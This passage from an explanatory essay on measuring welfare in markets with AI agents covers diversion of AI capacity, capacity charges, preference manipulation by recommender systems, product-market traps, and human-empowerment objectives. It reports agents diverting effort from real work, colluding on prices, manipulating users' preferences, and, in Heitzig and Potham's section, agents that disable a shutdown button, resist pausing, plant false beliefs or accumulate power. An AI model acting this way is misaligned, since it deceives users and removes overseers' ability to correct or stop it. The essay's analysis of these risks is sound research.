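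With a single sector and some diversion, all three terms are negative in any stable equilibrium like the two in the table. In Pinter's example, firms install 1 unit of capacity. The last bit of capacity reduces welfare by 0.200 and brings a benefit of only 0.141, and the best level is about 0.86 units.

### Verification and capacity charges

An owner could also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the work. A firm's agent diverts less when the firm verifies more, but if every firm does so, useful output grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly cancels the improvement. Because each owner buys verification assuming wages won't change, owners together may buy too much of it. Without shared risk, a small cut in everyone's verification would raise welfare. With shared risk, more verification also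 makes a common loss less likely, so its overall effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

Moving some money from capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. Firms then have slightly less AI but lose less of it to diversion, so useful output stays about the same while the risk falls. Pinter shows that welfare rises if all firms make a small shift of this kind from the levels they would choose for themselves.

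A charge on AI capacity has less predictable effects when there is more than one sector. In Pinter's example, agents in one sector divert 61% of their capacity and agents in another divert 0.25%. The first sector could be software and the second devices, which consumers use together. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work on software then pays better, so the software agents divert less. This reduction outweighs the extra diversion in the device sector.

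The table gives the effect of a small charge, per unit of the charge.

| | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

Charging device makers lowers welfare because it shrinks the sector whose growth kept the software agents at work. It no longer does so if consumers can easily substitute one good for the other. A regulator who can't tell which sector is which could charge both and still get most of the benefit. A small common charge raised welfare in all 27 combinations of agents' rewards that Pinter tried. But the gains are small. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity improved welfare as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption would.

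### Which remedy suits which failure

Changing the agent works best when its behaviour costs its principal money, because the principal then wants the change. Examples are the office shop's giveaways, GPT-4o's one-sided cooperation, and sellers that raise prices until their customers leave. Better instructions or training can help, as long as the principal also checks for side effects that the training reward doesn't measure, such as misleading pitches.

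When an agent's behaviour benefits its principal but harms others, a principal who changes the agent will be at a disadvantage to competitors who don't change theirs. Refunds, deposits and batch auctions suit these cases better because they work on selfish agents. Collusion is harder to deal with because it can arise without any message or agreement that a rule could forbid. But Chen and colleagues cite evidence that auction formats and platform rules affect whether pricing algorithms collude, so a marketplace has some influence over it.

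Other failures require changing both the agents and the rules. Honest bargaining agents could make trades that no rule can get selfish agents to make, but their owners need assurance that the other side's agent is honest too. A marketplace could provide it by admitting only agents that have passed a test of honest reporting. Similarly, in Pinter's model, all firms would benefit if each moved some money from capacity to verification, but no firm gains by doing so alone, so a regulator would have to require it of everyone.

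## When measured welfare rises and people are no better off

Measured total surplus can rise without making anyone better off, even if every agent is loyal, the marketplace has stopped its sellers from cheating, and everybody agrees how much a dollar to Ana counts against a dollar to Ben. The agents may have changed what people want. The measure may also compare a purchase with the wrong alternative, count payoffs that belong to software, or leave out losses of things that never had a price.

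### Agents that change what people want

Ben would pay up to $400 for either of two laptops. Over a few weeks, his agent shows him glowing reviews of the more expensive one until he would pay $600 for it, then buys it for $450. He has gained $150 of surplus by his new preferences but lost $50 by his old ones.

An agent can learn to do this without any commission from the seller. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that scoring the agent on the user's satisfaction at each moment can be enough. In the paper's example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first recommendation and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates later ones 100. The running total is −100 after the first recommendation, zero after the second and 100 after the third, so converting Bob is the best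 policy for a system that plans more than two steps ahead.

Recommendation systems often have a score of this kind, because developers reward them for each click as it happens. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about personalised assistants, which try to satisfy the preferences they have inferred so far.

Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might choose clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases where preferences can change once, irreversibly. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the person would be more satisfied on average after it than they could ever be without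 it.

Studies suggest that platforms affect people on a large scale. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both results suggest that a system could change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, though neither shows that one has done so.

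Using a person's initial preferences as the standard protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had already believed them, an agent that served his initial preferences would keep feeding them to him, and would draw him back in if he began to have doubts. Serving initial preferences can also lead people into lives they dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. An agent that serves this ambition will push him into that life.

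If the new preferences are the standard, an agent can justify almost any change by altering the person until they approve of it. Bob's ratings could equally describe piano lessons that he hates at first and later wouldn't give up, and most people would then praise the agent for persisting. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge how he came to change his mind, which his satisfaction ratings don't record.

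Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious standard. An agent may influence someone only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences, θ, that the person could come to have:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is expected utility measured by those preferences. This stops the agent from converting Bob, but it also stops the piano lessons, since the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, and each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. For a shopping agent, the cautious standard costs little, since it can buy what Ben asked for without working on his tastes. It would cost much more in an agent meant to teach or to treat people.

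### Products that people wish nobody had

Surplus can mislead even when preferences stay fixed, because it compares having a product with being the only person without it. The better comparison may be with a world where nobody has it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate the two comparisons. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) their utility from not using it. At price p, a user's ordinary consumer surplus is

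u(1, X) − p − u(0, X),

and the value to that user of the product existing at all is

u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0).

Ordinary surplus equals the true value if use of the product doesn't affect non-users. If it makes non-users worse off, ordinary surplus is too high, and it can be positive when the true value is negative.

In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A randomly drawn offer determined whether they would be paid to do it, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The students answered first assuming that everyone else kept their accounts, and then assuming that the other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate for money.

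Finally, participants put a price on a deactivation that covered everyone in the study at their university, including themselves. They could ask for a payment in return or give one up to make it happen. The experimenters promised to carry out the deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students.

| Average value of four weeks' access to a current user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
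| Others keep their accounts | $55 | $47 |
| Others have been asked to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone deactivating | −$24 | −$6 |

Ordinary consumer surplus is $55 per TikTok user, yet the average user would pay $24 for the whole campus to be without it. So for the average user, being without TikTok while others have it is $79 worse than nobody having it. This can happen even if users are neither irrational nor addicted, because each does better by joining when the others have joined.

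A company can raise ordinary consumer surplus by making life worse for non-users. If being left out becomes $10 more unpleasant, each user's measured surplus rises by $10, even though the product hasn't improved. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, the average value stayed large and positive even when everyone would lose access, which suggests that a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the Instagram result. Doubt about whether the campus-wide Instagram deactivation would happen probably doesn't explain it either. Students thought there was only about a 45% chance of it happening, but those who thought it more likely gave more negative values.

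The size of the effect is less certain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. A policy brief on the experiment, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), also reports that 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% had been willing to pay for the campus-wide deactivation. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it and 46% had been willing to pay. Many users do seem to be caught in a trap, but estimates of how many depend on the question researchers ask.

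AI agents could create such a trap themselves. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model's price advantages would nearly cancel if both sides had it. If it cost each side an extra $2 per deal, both would still have a reason to use it, and each would end up about $2 worse off than if both had kept the weaker model. Yet a survey of what buyers would lose by giving up the stronger model would show a surplus of 45 cents, because it saves them $2.45 on price and costs them $2.

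Some people like these products and would lose out if a government banned them, since 40% of the TikTok users weren't willing to pay to remove it. That is a good reason to target the source of the harm, and Bursztyn and colleagues see the clearest case for restricting features that make people more afraid of being left out. But the ordinary surplus figure still can't show whether a product makes people better off, so a researcher who suspects a trap has to ask what people would pay for the product to exist, as well as what they would pay to use it.

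### Whose payoffs are counted

Total measured welfare can also rise because it includes payoffs that benefit nobody. For example, one AI system might design data centres and another might build them. They trade designs for computing power, and each gains according to the values it was programmed with. If the new data centres only ever produce more designs for data centres, the total surplus between the two systems grows without any person getting anything. National statistics might not reveal this, because gross domestic product includes new equipment, even though it leaves out most goods that firms use up in making other goods.

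A more immediate case is a training method that gives the model a payoff of its own. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a small language model to maximise

W = √(U × L),

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. They chose this form because W is zero if either side gets nothing, and because it rewards improvements for the worse-off side. The two kinds of welfare are weighted averages of scores.

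| Ingredient | Weight in user's welfare | Weight in model's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Little delay from reasoning | 0.3 | – |
| Reasoning in the required format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the table of payoffs the model writes while reasoning | – | 0.2 |

Nothing in the last column is evidence that the model's existence goes well or badly for it. Two-fifths of the model's "welfare" (L) is compliance with the format and method the researchers wanted. If the user's welfare (U) is 0.64 and L is 0.49, "social welfare" (W) is 0.56. Better formatting and a better payoff table could raise L to 0.81 and W to 0.72, a 29% increase with no change for the user.

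Users did benefit in practice. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that W rose by 7.2% and answer quality by 4.9% on the kinds of task used in training. In a separate study, user satisfaction rose by 11.3%. L is best defended as a useful training signal with a misleading name. It may also stand for the interests of the company that runs the model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note that a provider paid by subscription saves money on short answers, while one that charges per token (a word or part of a word) earns more from long ones, and that their method can adjust the payoffs to suit either. In that case W describes a bargain between a customer and a company, and calling the company's share the model's welfare hides the fact that the company gains.

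The question of who counts also affects a standard argument for markets. Under the second welfare theorem, society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, given certain conditions on preferences and technology. A government can therefore pursue fairness through transfers and leave efficiency to the market. Perrier argues that, in an economy with AI systems too capable for institutions to keep up with, the usual way of establishing this for a given outcome requires that:

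1. the achievable combinations of welfare have a shape that prices can support;
2. it is settled whose welfare counts;
3. rights that no payment can replace have their own protection;
4. if an AI system's preferences vary with context, a stable rule says which ones count;
5. nobody can manipulate people's preferences between the transfers and the trading;
6. prices or rules cover AI systems that modify or copy themselves;
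7. institutions can verify that the outcome is the intended one.

Perrier represents the second condition by giving each person and AI system a weight between 0 and 1, and takes no position on what an AI system's weight should be. A change counts as a Pareto improvement only if it leaves no person or AI system with a weight above zero worse off, so even a weight of 0.01 would give an AI system the same power as Ben to prevent a change from counting as one.

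A weighted sum of human and AI welfare depends on the number of AI copies as well as the weight each copy gets. If an hour of computing could give Ana 10 points of welfare or give 100 copies of an AI system 0.2 points each, giving it to the copies produces the larger sum whenever a copy's welfare has more than half the weight of Ana's. With 1,000 copies, any weight above one twentieth is enough.

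If some AI systems have experiences that go well or badly, leaving them out of welfare measures treats real suffering as worthless merely because it happens in a machine. The case against counting them now is that a score in a program isn't evidence of experience, and anyone who can copy software cheaply could outweigh everyone else by making copies. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) limits its theory to people and the planet for now, but is open to revision on credible evidence that AI systems can feel. Uncertainty about AI welfare is a good reason to investigate it and report it separately, but it doesn't justify adding a training score to human welfare as though the two measured the same thing.

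### Freedom as well as satisfaction

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a little personal freedom. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sexual content. A prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let an impressionable neighbour read it. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it.

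| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Neighbour's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| The prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| The neighbour reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

If each man decides what he reads, nobody reading the book should rank above the prude reading it, because the prude prefers that. Likewise, the neighbour reading it should rank above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so the overall ranking is circular. Sen's theorem says that any rule that follows every unanimous preference and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each will produce a circular ranking for some sets of preferences.

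The two men could agree that the prude will read the book and his neighbour won't. Both prefer this to the neighbour reading it. Loyal AI agents could negotiate the deal in seconds, and measured total surplus would rise. But the prude would be reading a book he doesn't want to read, and his neighbour would be avoiding one he does. Somebody would also have to check that they kept their word, perhaps by monitoring what they read at home. Whether the deal is an improvement depends on whether people's wishes about each other's private lives should count, and willingness to pay doesn't distinguish those wishes from any others.

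Sen's capability approach instead measures how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in public life. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Income is only a rough guide to what people can do, since their needs differ.

The approach also explains what Ben could lose from a perfect shopping agent. If the agent buys exactly the laptop he would have chosen, his surplus is the same whether or not he could have overruled it, but his capabilities are greater if he could. The main difficulty is deciding which capabilities to include and how to weigh them when they conflict.

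### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid drawing up such a list. They propose that AI agents should increase people's power, which they define as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The agent doesn't need to learn which goals a person actually has.

For each possible goal g, C is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced slightly for delay. The estimate allows for human error and for how other people behave. An individual's power in bits is

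I = log₂ Σ Cᶻ, summed over all possible goals,

where z is above 1 and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. If their chance is only 50% for each goal, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and they have none. The measure therefore favours options that people can rely on.

The power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people,

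where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. At ξ = 1, P is 0.68 if Ben has 3 bits and Ana has 1, and it rises to 1 if both have 2. The full objective also combines P over time and over uncertain futures, and penalises large swings. The agent then favours actions that raise the result, without always choosing the highest-scoring one, because the measure may have missed something important.

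Several sensible habits follow from this objective. An agent would limit the options it offers, because a person who faces too many is less likely to pick the right one. If people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(z − 1), which is about 19 for β = 3 and z = 2. The agent would also ask people to confirm orders. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and loses little by waiting, the agent does best to ask for one confirmation.

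Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). A simulated robot shared a small grid with a person who was trying to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, although a locked door is an unusually easy case because almost any goal on the other side requires opening it.

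The weakest are less protected than they seem. If Ana and Ben each start with a choice of two goals, then at ξ = 1 no gain to Ben can make up for reducing Ana to a single goal. But if there are two other people instead of one, each also starting with two goals, Ana's loss is outweighed once both of them have more than four. To rule out such trades in a population of a million, ξ would have to be about 20, and the agent would then attend almost entirely to whoever had the fewest goals to choose from.

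Treating all goals alike is also a problem. If Ana can choose freely among 16 colours of phone and between two jobs, the colours contribute 4 bits and the jobs 1. An agent that took away her choice of job and offered her 64 colours would record an increase in her power from 5 bits to 6. A designer could give more weight to goals that people are likely to have, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, but the agent would then have to learn about preferences again.

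Heitzig and Potham also identify undesirable behaviour. The agent would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might even stop people from pausing it if they depended on it heavily. It could give people false beliefs about each other when this made them cooperate better, and it could gain more power for itself than it gave to anybody else. The model of human behaviour could make the agent's plans look better than they are. Somebody must also still decide who counts as human.

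Leaving people out of the calculation can seriously harm them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to empower one user while a bystander moved around the same grid. They used an older measure of power, based on how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Depending on the type of assistant and setting, the bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the environments. A real equivalent would be a manager's scheduling agent that reserves all the best meeting rooms. Heitzig and Potham's sum over everybody is meant to prevent this, but it can protect only the people the agent includes.

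### One measure or several

Every alternative to surplus has also required difficult choices. Defenders of surplus can fairly reply that a policy needs some measure. A marketplace that picks one rule over another has ranked their results, even if it never writes down a number. Without a metric, outsiders will find it harder to see what the marketplace valued and to check whether it was right.

A welfare assessment can use more than one measure. Ruan treats price, profit and gross domestic product as partial signals of value, alongside dimensions such as health, agency and security. Beyond critical thresholds, a gain in one dimension can't make up for a loss in another. The table applies this idea to an imaginary marketplace.

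| | Current rules | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surplus per user | $200 | $230 | $260 |
| Surplus of the worst-off tenth | $10 | $12 | $11 |
| Users who can cancel their agent's purchases | 95% | 95% | 60% |

Judged by total surplus alone, Rule B is best, but many users would lose control over their agents. If the marketplace requires that at least 90% of users can cancel, it chooses Rule A, which is no worse than the current rules by any of the three measures. Using several measures would also have exposed the fraud in Erlei and Meub's simulated market, where total income rose while customers became worse off.

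The drawback of using several measures is that they often don't settle which rule is better. The 90% requirement avoids the need to decide how many dollars of surplus justify taking the power to cancel from a third of users. But under that requirement, a rule that left 89% of users in control would fail however much surplus it created, while one that left 91% in control would pass. Ruan leaves a formula for setting such thresholds to later work.

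More measures also give a marketplace more chances to find one that went up. The marketplace can guard against this by publishing its measures and thresholds before it sees the results.
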